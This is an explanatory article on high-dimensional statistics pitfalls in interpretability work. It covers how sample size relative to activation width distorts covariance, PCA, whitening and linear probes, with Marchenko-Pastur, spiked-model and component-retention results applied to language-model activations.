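# High-dimensional statistics pitfalls in estimating structure from neural network activations

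## What is estimated from activations, and why does the number of samples matter?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network works by examining the numbers inside it. Much of this work is statistics. A researcher runs hundreds or thousands of texts through a language model, records the numbers that one part of the network produces for each text, and uses the recordings to estimate, for example, their average, the direction in which they vary most, or a linear rule that tells true statements from false ones. Each recording often contains more numbers than there are recordings. High-dimensional statistics is the theory of estimation in that situation, and it predicts errors that people used to ordinary data may not expect. For example, samples of pure noise appear to have main directions of variation, and a linear rule can perfectly sort examples by labels assigned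 by coin flip.

### Activations, width and sample count

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer outputs a vector of numbers called the activation. The width d is the number of coordinates in that vector. BERT-base, the smaller of Google's two text models in *BERT* (2018), has 12 layers and a width of 768. In Meta's Llama 3 family, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the width ranges from 4,096 at 8 billion parameters to 16,384 at 405 billion. The largest recent models have grown mostly in ways other than width. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a width of 7,168 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* has the same width. Kimi K3 has about 25,000 times as many parameters as BERT-base but is only about nine times as wide.

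The sample count n is the number of activation vectors used in an estimate, and it varies far more than the width. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) estimates covariances in several chat models from a few hundred texts each. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) trains classifiers on activations for 113 tasks, treating 1,024 examples as sufficient data and testing scarcity with as few as two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) feeds film-review sentences to a BERT with random weights to test whether standard methods would find structure in it. *Before the Choice* (2026) looks for traces of continuations that a model did not choose. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual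 Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) both try to detect false answers. The second uses up to 32 sampled answers to each of 20,000 quiz questions. The last column of the table gives the aspect ratio, γ = d/n.

| Study | Model or dataset | Width d | Samples n | γ = d/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 17 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | at most 1,024 | 4 or more |
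| Méloux and colleagues | BERT, random weights | 768 | 300 | 2.6 |
| *Before the Choice* | main probe | 5,376 | 2,625 | 2.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, smallest dataset | 4,096 | 4,135 | 1.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, largest dataset | 4,096 | 20,000 | 0.2 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1.22 million | 0.0025 |

Lee and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest, so they trained each classifier on only about 3,300 of the 4,135 examples, in 4,096 dimensions.

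Some popular methods can run on very little data. A persona vector, a direction meant to capture a character trait, is the average activation under prompts that encourage the trait minus the average under prompts that discourage it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) combines five prompt templates with twelve questions, giving 60 responses for each average. The original method uses five prompt pairs, twenty extraction questions and ten responses to each combination, giving 1,000 responses for each average before filtering.

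### The basic estimates

Suppose a toy network has d = 2 and a researcher has recorded five activations: (8, 7), (2, 1), (6, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4). Their mean is m = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ = (5, 4). Centring the activations, which means subtracting m from each, gives (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0).

The sample covariance is the d × d matrix

S = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ.

The diagonal of the sample covariance matrix S holds the variance of each coordinate, and the entry in row j and column k measures how much coordinates j and k vary together. For the five activations, the rows of S are (5, 4) and (4, 5), so the two coordinates mostly rise and fall together. S is an estimate of the population covariance C, the matrix that infinitely many activations from the same source would give.

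An eigenvector of S is a direction v that S scales without turning, so S v = λ v. If v has length 1, its eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the data along v. Principal component analysis (PCA) lists these directions from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. In the example, they are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 9, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. The first principal component accounts for 90% of the total variance, so each activation could be summarized by its position along that direction alone.

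Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated. A common formula is z = S^(−1/2) (x − m), where S^(−1/2) has the same eigenvectors as S but eigenvalues 1/√λ. Here its rows are (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). It maps the centred point (3, 3) to (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so a long thin cloud becomes a square. Because the formula divides by √λ, underestimating an eigenvalue inflates the whitened data along its eigenvector.

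A linear probe predicts a property of the input from a weighted sum of the coordinates, w·x + b. Say that the five activations came from false statements, and that five true statements gave the same pattern shifted by (4, 0). The simplest choice of w is the difference of means, m₁ − m₀ = (4, 0), which amounts to reading the first coordinate and ignoring the second. With the threshold halfway between the classes it gets eight of the ten right. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies the same difference by the inverse of the covariance within the classes:

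w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), here proportional to (5, −4).

Subtracting the second coordinate cancels much of the variation that has nothing to do with truth, and LDA gets all ten right. (These are the same ten points that fixed the weights, which is a weak test.)

Many published probes use logistic regression instead. It turns the score into a probability, pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^−(w·xᵢ + b)), and picks the w and b that minimise

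−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the label, 0 or 1. This is the form in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which applies it to the activation at the last token of a sentence. The term with α penalises large weights, and the researcher tunes α on separate data.

PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most, without using labels, while a probe uses the labels to find what differs between the classes, even if that difference accounts for little of the variance. In the hallucination data of Lee and colleagues, the factual and false examples were 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along the difference of means, but that direction accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. A plot of the first two principal components could easily fail to show this separation.

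### When n is close to d, or below it

Introductory statistics mostly assumes that n is much larger than d. When it isn't, the data can contain fewer numbers than there are unknowns to estimate. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which is 3 for the toy network, about 295,000 for BERT-base, and about 8.4 million at d = 4,096. A set of n activations contains nd numbers, so 1,024 activations of width 4,096 provide about 4.2 million numbers for estimating 8.4 million entries.

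The sample covariance of n activations has rank at most n − 1, meaning at most n − 1 eigenvalues above zero. This is because the n centred vectors add up to zero, so any one of them is minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most n − 1 directions. For example, if we keep only the first two toy activations, (8, 7) and (2, 1), both rows of S become (18, 18), and the eigenvalues are 36 and 0. The estimated variance along (1, −1) is now zero, though the other three activations show that there is variance in that direction. With 64 model runs, as Reblitz-Richardson points out, the rank is at most 63.

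At n = 1,024 and d = 4,096, at least 3,073 eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix S are exactly zero, whatever the network. S therefore has no inverse, and neither LDA nor whitening can run without some modification. The non-zero eigenvalues are also distorted, because the total variance in S is correct on average but is confined to a quarter of the directions. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the 1,023 non-zero eigenvalues would average about 4. Raising n slightly above d makes S invertible in principle, but its smallest eigenvalues are then close to zero, and inverting S magnifies their errors.

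Even the mean, which has only d unknowns, can be estimated poorly, because errors add up across coordinates even when each one is small. The expected squared length of the error in a sample mean is tr(C)/n, where the trace tr(C) is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. If every variance is 1, this is d/n, the aspect ratio. For a difference between two means of 60 responses each, as in the smaller persona-vector recipe, the expected squared length is d(1/60 + 1/60). At a width of 4,096, each coordinate is off by only about 0.18 standard deviations, but the whole error vector has a length of about 11.7. If the trait shifted 100 of the coordinates by half a standard deviation each, the true difference would have length 5, and the estimated direction would be mostly noise.

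Estimates of the covariance matrix are no more accurate. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the squared errors of S, summed over all entries, average d(d + 1)/(n − 1). The squared entries of the true matrix sum to d, so the ratio is again very nearly γ. At n = 1,024 and d = 4,096, a typical off-diagonal entry is wrong by only about 0.03, but the Frobenius norm of the error is twice that of the true matrix, so a matrix of zeros would be a closer estimate than S.

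So n has to be judged relative to d. Three hundred sentences in BERT give a worse covariance estimate than 4,000 sentences in a model more than five times as wide. Both calculations assume equal variance in every coordinate, but the variance in real activations is much less even. In Reblitz-Richardson's recordings from Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate held 59% of it. γ is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

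The effect is visible well above n = d. Bhandari and colleagues fitted LDA to 20,000 examples, which is 6.5 per coordinate for Llama-3.2-3B and 9.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, and to all 1.22 million. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Using all the data raised AUROC from 0.557 to 0.610 on Llama and from 0.599 to 0.632 on Qwen. The layer that did best in validation also changed for Llama, which may explain part of its gain, but both Qwen probes come from the same layer.

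Small samples can also hide structure. In *Before the Choice*, the score on one control task rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 cases to 421 and 852. A researcher who stopped at 218 cases might have concluded that the information was missing from the activations.

### Noise, learning and use

A pattern in a set of activations can be an accident of the sample. It can also be stable across samples but unrelated to training, or be a product of training that the network doesn't use. Repeating the analysis on fresh inputs from the same source shows whether the pattern was sampling noise, and repeating it on the same architecture with random weights shows whether the pattern depends on training. To find out whether the network uses the pattern, researchers have to alter it and see if the output changes. High-dimensional statistics mainly addresses sampling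 noise.

More data does not settle whether the network learned the pattern. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows this with a simulation. It passes pairs of numbers between −1 and 1 through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network with random weights, and trains a linear probe to recover the original pair. The probe succeeded almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. This result would hold for any number of fresh samples, because the inputs are mixed in enough random ways that some weighted sum of the results gives back the original numbers.

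Méloux and colleagues studied an untrained BERT, which had learned nothing about sentiment. Several principal components of its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe beat chance in cross-validation. It is unclear how much of this result was noise from having 300 sentences in 768 dimensions, and how much was real information about the words of the review, which even random weights pass along. Repeating the analysis on new sentences, unlike comparing with another random network, would separate the two.

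Méloux and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and others in which probes recovered properties that a network encoded but did not use in its computation. Inferring from geometry that a network does not use a property is just as unsafe. Reblitz-Richardson found that in OLMo-3, an open chat model, directions associated with moral content lie mostly outside the narrow set of directions in which activations vary at the token where the model decides whether to refuse a request. Reblitz-Richardson does not conclude that moral content has no influence on refusal, because the finding is geometric and only an intervention on the activations could establish that causal claim.

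## What does a covariance matrix of pure noise look like, and when is a principal component real?

Suppose that a layer of width 4,096 produced nothing but noise, with every coordinate independent of the others and of variance 1. The population covariance would be the identity matrix, all its eigenvalues would equal 1, and no direction would matter more than any other. If a researcher recorded 1,000 activations from this layer and ran PCA, the first principal component would still have a variance of about 9.1 and the 1,000th about 1.05. The other 3,096 eigenvalues would be zero. (These numbers assume a known mean of zero, so no eigenvalue is lost to centring.)

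### Why noise has principal components

If we choose a direction before seeing the data, the sample variance of this noise along it will be close to 1, with a standard error of √(2/n), or about 0.045. But PCA uses the data to find the direction with the largest sample variance, and in 4,096 dimensions there are many directions to choose from.

Having fewer samples than coordinates adds to the effect by raising the average non-zero eigenvalue to 4.1. If the 1,000 activations had equal lengths and were exactly orthogonal, every non-zero eigenvalue would equal that average. But random vectors of this width are only nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude, and these small overlaps add up across about 500,000 pairs. Some directions align slightly with many activations and others with few, so the eigenvalues spread above and below 4.1.

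Sample eigenvalues also spread widely in small examples. In *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, Johnstone (2001) drew ten samples of ten independent normal variables, all with variance 1. The sample eigenvalues ranged from 0.003 to 3.07, a ratio of about 1,000, even though the true eigenvalues all equal 1.

Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published the general law in 1967. Let the coordinates be independent noise with variance σ², and let d and n both grow while the aspect ratio γ stays fixed. The non-zero sample eigenvalues then fill the interval between two edges,

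a = σ²(1 − √γ)² and b = σ²(1 + √γ)²,

with density

f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγσ²x).

If γ is above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. For d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, γ is 4.096 and √γ is 2.024, so the nonzero eigenvalues range from 1.05 to 9.14. This range shrinks to the point σ² only as γ goes to zero. Even with 20,000 activations, about five per coordinate, the noise eigenvalues range from 0.30 to 2.11.

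### How far the largest noise eigenvalue strays

The upper edge is a limit, and in a finite sample the largest eigenvalue lands a little above or below it. Johnstone worked out the distribution for normal data. When n is smaller than d, the largest eigenvalue of S for noise of variance 1 is approximately μ + sW, where

μ = (√(d − 1) + √n)² / n,

s = (√(d − 1) + √n) (1/√(d − 1) + 1/√n)^(1/3) / n,

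and W follows the Tracy-Widom distribution, a lopsided bell curve with mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27. (When n is larger than d, √(n − 1) replaces √(d − 1) and √d replaces √n; the final division by n stays.) In the running example μ is 9.14 and s is 0.035. The 99th percentile of W is 2.02, so pure noise would produce an eigenvalue above 9.21 only once in a hundred samples.

The cutoff between noise and something else is therefore sharp. An eigenvalue of 9.0 is nine times the true variance but unremarkable here, while 9.5 would be overwhelming evidence against pure noise. The approximation also works for small samples. In Johnstone's 10,000 simulated 10 × 10 datasets, 95.4% of the largest eigenvalues fell below the theoretical 95th percentile, and 99.1% fell below the 99th.

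An eigenvalue beyond this line rules out independent noise with well-behaved values, but it does not identify what caused it. *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) applies the test to weight matrices rather than activations. Prakash and Martin shuffle all the entries of a trained matrix, fit a Marchenko-Pastur law to the result, and count the eigenvalues beyond the edge plus a Tracy-Widom margin. In one layer of a small image classifier, they found none early in training and nine after very long training, when accuracy on new images had collapsed. Shuffling destroys any pattern in where the entries sit, so these outliers must come from the values themselves, for example from a few extreme entries.

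### Spikes, and when they become visible

To ask when PCA can find a real direction, statisticians add one to the noise. Johnstone introduced the spiked covariance model, in which the population covariance is

C = σ²I + θ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + θₖuₖuₖᵀ.

Each uⱼ is a unit vector, and θⱼ is the variance that the signal adds in that direction. The number of directions, k, is small compared with d. The total variance along a spike is ℓ = σ² + θ. We set σ² = 1 for now, so ℓ is in units of the noise variance.

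A spike shows up in the sample only if ℓ exceeds 1 + √γ. Above that threshold, its sample eigenvalue settles near

λ = ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)),

and the squared cosine between the estimated and the true direction settles near

cos² = (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)).

At or below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to the noise edge (1 + √γ)², as if there were no spike, and the squared cosine converges to zero. This abrupt change is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) transition. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005, *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*) proved it for complex-valued normal data with at least as many samples as coordinates, and conjectured that real data would have the same threshold. Baik and Silverstein (2004, *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*) established the eigenvalue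 limits for real and complex data at every aspect ratio, without assuming a normal distribution. Paul (2007, *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*) showed that the eigenvectors also go through a transition. Johnstone and Yang (2018, *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*) collect the proofs for non-normal data.

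In the running example the threshold is 3.02. A spike with ℓ = 10 appears as an eigenvalue of about 14.6. The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.65, so they are 36 degrees apart. A spike with ℓ = 2 is below the threshold, so the first principal component gives no information about its direction, even though that direction has twice the variance of any other.

Chance covariances between the spike direction and the other directions cause both the overestimate and the tilt. If the axes are rotated so that the first one points along the spike, the first coordinate is uncorrelated with the other 4,095 in the population. In a sample of 1,000, it has a chance covariance of around √(ℓ/n) with each of them, which is 0.1 for ℓ = 10. Each covariance is small, but their squares add up to γℓ, or about 41, so the vector of chance covariances has a length of about 6.4, compared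 with a true variance of 10. The direction of largest sample variance tilts away from the spike towards this vector, which raises the eigenvalue.

Johnstone and Yang make this exact by splitting S into the sample variance s₁₁ of the spike coordinate, the vector s₁₂ of its chance covariances with the others, and the sample covariance S₂₂ of the noise coordinates. The eigenvalue then has to satisfy

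λ = s₁₁ + s₁₂ᵀ(λI − S₂₂)⁻¹s₁₂.

As d and n grow, the solution approaches the formula for λ above. When ℓ is below 1 + √γ, the limiting equation has no solution beyond the noise edge, so the spike does not produce an eigenvalue outside the bulk.

Fresh activations measured along the estimated direction would have a variance of 1 + (ℓ − 1)cos², or about 6.9, compared with 14.6 in the sample that produced the estimate and 10 along the true direction. Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, point out that the upward bias in the eigenvalue, γℓ/(ℓ − 1), falls only to γ as the spike grows, although it becomes trivial as a share of ℓ.

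These formulas are limits, but they work well at realistic sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 samples of 2,000 variables with spikes of 3 and 4, for which the theory predicts sample eigenvalues of 6 and 6.67. They observed 5.85 and 6.40 with normal data, and 6.01 and 6.73 with variables that took the values −1 and 1. For the smaller spike, the sample eigenvalue is about twice the true variance, and the predicted squared cosine between the sample and true directions is only 0.25, so the estimated direction is mostly wrong. Their simulation also included a direction with a variance of 0.1. When d exceeds n, such a direction produces no distinguishable eigenvalue, because many of the sample eigenvalues are zero anyway. PCA with fewer samples than variables therefore can't show that a network's activations have unusually low variance in some direction.

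The table gives the predictions at a width of 4,096.

| Samples n | γ | Non-zero noise eigenvalues | Visible if ℓ exceeds | Squared cosine, ℓ = 2 | Squared cosine, ℓ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 17.1 | 9.80 to 26.3 | 5.13 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.10 | 1.05 to 9.14 | 3.02 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 20,000 | 0.205 | 0.30 to 2.11 | 1.45 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 400,000 | 0.010 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

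Solving the threshold for n gives n > d/(ℓ − 1)², so in theory 51 samples are enough to make a spike of 10 visible at this width. Estimating its direction accurately takes many more, about 4,600 for a squared cosine of 0.9 between the estimated and true directions.

Very strong directions can be estimated accurately from relatively few samples. *The Statistics and Mathematics of High Dimension Low Sample Size* shows that whether a sample eigenvector is accurate depends on the dimension divided by the product of sample size and spike size. If one direction held 59% of the variance, as the dominant coordinate in Qwen2.5-7B does, and the rest were flat noise at width 4,096, its variance would be about 5,900 times that of any other direction. The estimate from 100 samples would then have a squared cosine above 0.99 with the true direction. High-dimensional noise mainly distorts the moderate components,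 which are often the ones researchers want to interpret.

The transition also limits PCA specifically, not every method of analyzing the data. Suppose the spike with ℓ = 2 comes from two equally common classes whose means are two standard deviations apart. PCA on 1,000 activations would miss the direction between the class means. With the labels, the difference of the sample means would have a squared cosine of about 0.2 with that direction, which is poor but far better than chance.

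### Which variance has to exceed which threshold?

The literature describes the transition in terms of three quantities that are easy to mix up.

| Quantity | Condition for a visible spike | At σ² = 1, γ = 4.096 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance added to the noise, θ | θ > σ²√γ | 2.02 |
| Total population variance, ℓ = σ² + θ | ℓ > σ²(1 + √γ) | 3.02 |
| Sample eigenvalue, λ | λ > σ²(1 + √γ)² | 9.14 |

The three conditions are consistent. When ℓ is exactly 1 + √γ, the formula for λ gives (1 + √γ)², so a spike emerges from the upper edge of the noise range. Johnstone and Paul note that the threshold for the population eigenvalue lies inside the range of sample eigenvalues that noise produces. In the running example, a population eigenvalue of 5 is therefore detectable, but a sample eigenvalue of 5 is not evidence of signal because it falls within the noise range.

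Some work on language models confuses these quantities. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) detects hallucinations from the eigenvalues of activations in a sliding window of tokens. It defines θ as the variance added to the noise but requires θ to exceed σ²(1 + √γ), which is the threshold for the total variance. It calls this equivalent to a population eigenvalue above σ²(1 + √γ)², which is the threshold for the sample eigenvalue. By that second criterion, a spike with ℓ = 5 would be undetectable, though its sample eigenvalue would be about 10.1. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) repeats the first mistake.

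The slip probably did not affect the detection results, because the detector is a classifier trained on spectral statistics, and none of the listed statistics uses the threshold. Ettori's compression method correctly compares sample eigenvalues with the sample edge. But the wrong formula would mislead someone planning how much data to collect. For a spike that adds θ = 1 to noise of variance 1, it requires 1 to be larger than 1 + √γ, which is impossible at any sample size, while the correct formula requires more than 4,096 samples.

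The squared cosine also has two common forms. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* quotes a result of Johnstone and Lu as (ω² − c)/(ω² + cω), where ω is the added variance relative to the noise and c is the aspect ratio. With ω = 9 and c = 4.096, this again gives 0.65. The definition of γ varies between papers too. With four samples per coordinate, γ is 0.25 as defined here, 4 in Johnstone's 2001 paper and 2 in Baik, Ben Arous and Péché's paper. The threshold is 1.5 in all three cases, but using one paper's formula with another paper's value of γ gives a wrong result.

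### How many components to keep

Many common rules for choosing the number of components ignore the sample size n. One rule is to keep enough components to explain 90% of the variance. In the pure-noise example, that takes about 760 components, although 90% of the true variance is spread over 3,686 directions. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the layer uses less than a fifth of its width. The broken-stick rule compares each component's share of the variance with the lengths of the pieces of a randomly broken stick. John Spouge, reviewing *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data*, objected that this rule also ignores the amount of data.

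Another habit is to plot the eigenvalues in order and look for an elbow. Johnstone shows how to replace this visual judgment with a test, using 162 recordings of a speech sound measured at 256 frequencies. Johnstone set aside three obviously large eigenvalues, estimated σ² from the average of the rest, and compared the fourth with the 99th percentile for noise in the remaining dimensions. The fourth was 3,447 and the percentile was 1,768 (neither divided by n), so the fourth was too large for noise. The same argument worked down to the twelfth. Kritchman and Nadler (2008), in *Determining the number of components in a factor model*, use the same random-matrix theory to estimate the number of components in a mixture.

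The test rejects the hypothesis that the remaining variances are all equal, and even a gentle slope in the noise variances can cause a rejection. The result therefore doesn't show that the speech data contain twelve distinct signals. In activations, the background variance is far from flat, so the test can reject for a very large number of components.

Keeping every component that passes such a test is not the best way to clean up data, either. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, asked where to cut if the aim is to reconstruct a low-rank signal with the smallest squared error. They work with the singular values y of the d × n data matrix, which are related to the eigenvalues of S by λ = y²/n. Let N be the larger of d and n, and β the smaller divided by the larger. The best cutoff is

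y > λ*(β)·√N·σ, where λ*(β) = √(2(β + 1) + 8β/((β + 1) + √(β² + 14β + 1))).

For a square matrix, λ* is 4/√3, or about 2.31, while the noise ends at 2. In the running example, β is 0.244 and λ* is 1.75, so the rule keeps components with eigenvalues above 12.6. Because the noise ends at 9.14, the rule discards some components between 9.14 and 12.6 that are certainly real.

It does so because a weak component is too inaccurate to help. The spike with ℓ = 5 has an eigenvalue of 10.1, far beyond anything noise would produce, but its estimated direction has a squared cosine of only 0.37 with the true one. Leaving the component out gives an average squared error of 4 per activation, which is the signal variance along it, while keeping it gives about 8.2. For ℓ = 10, the error is 9 if the component is left out and about 6.5 if it is kept. The two errors are equal at ℓ = 7.9.

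As a result, even knowing the true number of components is not enough to minimize the error. For square matrices, Gavish and Donoho's worst-case error is 5 units if one keeps exactly the true number of components, 3 with the optimal cutoff, and 2 with the best possible adjustment of the singular values. This further reduction is one reason to shrink eigenvalues instead of only keeping or dropping them.

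If σ is unknown, Gavish and Donoho estimate the cutoff from the median singular value. For a square matrix, the cutoff is 2.858 times the median. For other shapes, the multiplier is approximately 0.56β³ − 0.95β² + 1.82β + 1.43, which is about 1.83 in the example. The median must include only as many singular values as the smaller dimension, here 1,000. If software pads the list to 4,096 with zeros, the median is zero and the rule keeps every component.

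Components below the cutoff are not necessarily noise. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026) met a version of this problem in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, when removing 70% of the weights from an image classifier with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 71.5% with a method that treated everything below the Marchenko-Pastur edge as random. It fell to 78.0% with a method that used the edge only as a guide to how much to remove from each layer, and then restored useful weights. Berlyand and colleagues do not claim that every direction below the edge is noise. In activations, a spike with ℓ = 2 is real but stays hidden until n passes 4,096.

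A researcher who wants to interpret a particular component can also split the data in half, run PCA on each half, and compare the results. With 500 activations in each half and a spike of ℓ = 10, the absolute cosine between the two first components would be about 0.47. For pure noise, it would typically be around 0.016.

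## Do real activations meet the theory's assumptions, and what counts as one sample?

The formulas for pure noise assume that every direction has the same variance, no single value is extreme, and each activation is an independent draw. Language-model activations violate all three assumptions. An eigenvalue above the Marchenko-Pastur edge is therefore much weaker evidence of structure in a real network than in a simulation, and 20,000 tokens can be equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent samples.

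### Spectra without a flat background

The eigenvalues of activations usually shrink gradually, roughly as a power law in which the kth largest is proportional to k^(−α). In 2019, Stringer and colleagues reported an α near 1 for the visual cortex of mice, and *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) cites similar findings for vision models and large language models. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) uses the same form for activations inside a language model's feed-forward layers. A larger α concentrates the variance in fewer directions. At a width of 4,096, the top tenth of the directions would hold 31% of the variance if α were 0.5, 74% if it were 1, and 97% if it were 1.5.

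A power-law spectrum has no flat noise level for spikes to rise above. Suppose α = 1 and d = 4,096, and a researcher computes the Marchenko-Pastur edge for 20,000 independent samples. Using the average eigenvalue as the noise variance σ² puts 218 population eigenvalues above the edge, while using the median puts 970 above it. The spectrum falls smoothly through both cutoffs, so neither separates signal from noise.

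A power law isn't evidence that the network has learned anything, either. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives one for token embeddings by assuming that a few tokens are very common and most are rare. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) passes small photographs through four layers with random weights and finds the images' power law in every layer. But inputs don't explain every case, since the power law in mouse cortex persisted when Stringer and colleagues showed the mice whitened images.

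### A few enormous values

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) described "rogue dimensions", coordinates so large that one to three of them dominate the cosine similarity between activations. Sun and colleagues (2024) described massive activations, single values far larger than the rest. According to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), these are often at least 10,000 times the median, though they are weaker in very small models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that they appear only in intermediate layers and in a few coordinates, which spike together.

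These values depend more on a token's position than on its meaning. In Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, where the first token's activation suddenly grows regardless of the text. Mao, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) that a single coordinate, fixed for each model, controls whether a token develops them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), however, describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers avoided the usual outliers by replacing Adam, the common training algorithm.

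Their size also varies between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Suppose that one coordinate is 8,000 at the first token of each 200-token document and zero elsewhere, while the other 1,535 coordinates have variance 1. The variance of the large coordinate is then 8,000² × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 318,000, which is 99.5% of the total. In PCA, the first principal component would only separate the first token of each document from the rest.

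Leaving out first tokens fixes this example. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes massive activations from outlier features, which occupy a whole coordinate. Dropping a token does not remove outlier features. Centring removes the offset if such a coordinate is large but constant, but a coordinate that varies widely from token to token still dominates the covariance matrix.

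### An estimate that only looks accurate

Koltchinskii and Lounici (2017), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, proved a result that seems to make high-dimensional covariance estimation much easier. Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue of the population covariance C, and let r = tr(C)/λ₁ be its effective rank. For independent normal samples, up to constant factors,

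E‖S − C‖ ≈ λ₁ · max(√(r/n), r/n),

where ‖S − C‖ is the largest error in the variance along any direction. When n exceeds r, the error relative to λ₁ therefore scales as √(r/n), and the width d does not appear. For flat noise r equals d, so nothing is gained. For a power law with α = 1 at a width of 4,096, r is only 8.9.

A single coordinate with very large variance pushes r close to 1. In Reblitz-Richardson's recordings from Qwen2.5-7B, where one coordinate held 59% of the variance, r is at most 1.7. With 240 independent samples, √(r/n) would be about 0.08, which suggests an error of about 8% of the largest eigenvalue, or about 5% of the total variance. The other 3,583 directions share the remaining 41%, an average of about 0.011% each, so an error that is small relative to the largest eigenvalue could still be more than 400 times the variance of a typical direction.

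Methods that invert the covariance, such as LDA, need the error in each direction to be small relative to the variance in that direction. The eigenvalues of C^(−1/2) S C^(−1/2), where C is the true covariance and S is the sample covariance, measure this and would all be 1 if the estimate were perfect. For independent normal data they follow the Marchenko-Pastur law whatever C is, so they depend on d/n, the ratio of dimensions to samples, and a low effective rank doesn't help.

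Very large values in a few coordinates can also make a layer seem simple. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, one or two components explained 50 to 90% of the variance in layers with such values, while models without them needed hundreds of components. A researcher can check for this by recomputing r after removing the largest coordinates or dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.

### How many samples is a document?

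Neighbouring tokens share a topic, a style and often a sentence, so their activations are similar. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this similarity in five language models on Wikipedia articles and a broader text collection. They centred and scaled the activations, then averaged the dot product between activations a given number of tokens apart. This autocorrelation grew with depth. At long distances it levelled off above zero because every text has its own average activation. Shuffling the tokens within each text removed the effect of order but left this text-wide correlation.

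Much of the correlation comes from content that persists across tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. When Cagnetta and Acevedo removed all the active features from the earlier tokens in a stretch of text, the autocorrelation fell by 44 to 68%. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that features active at earlier tokens help to reconstruct later activations, and that this benefit disappears with shuffled activations. Correlation can also arise without training. In a small transformer that Cagnetta and Acevedo later trained on artificial sentences, tokens were correlated from the start because attention with random weights averages almost evenly over the context.

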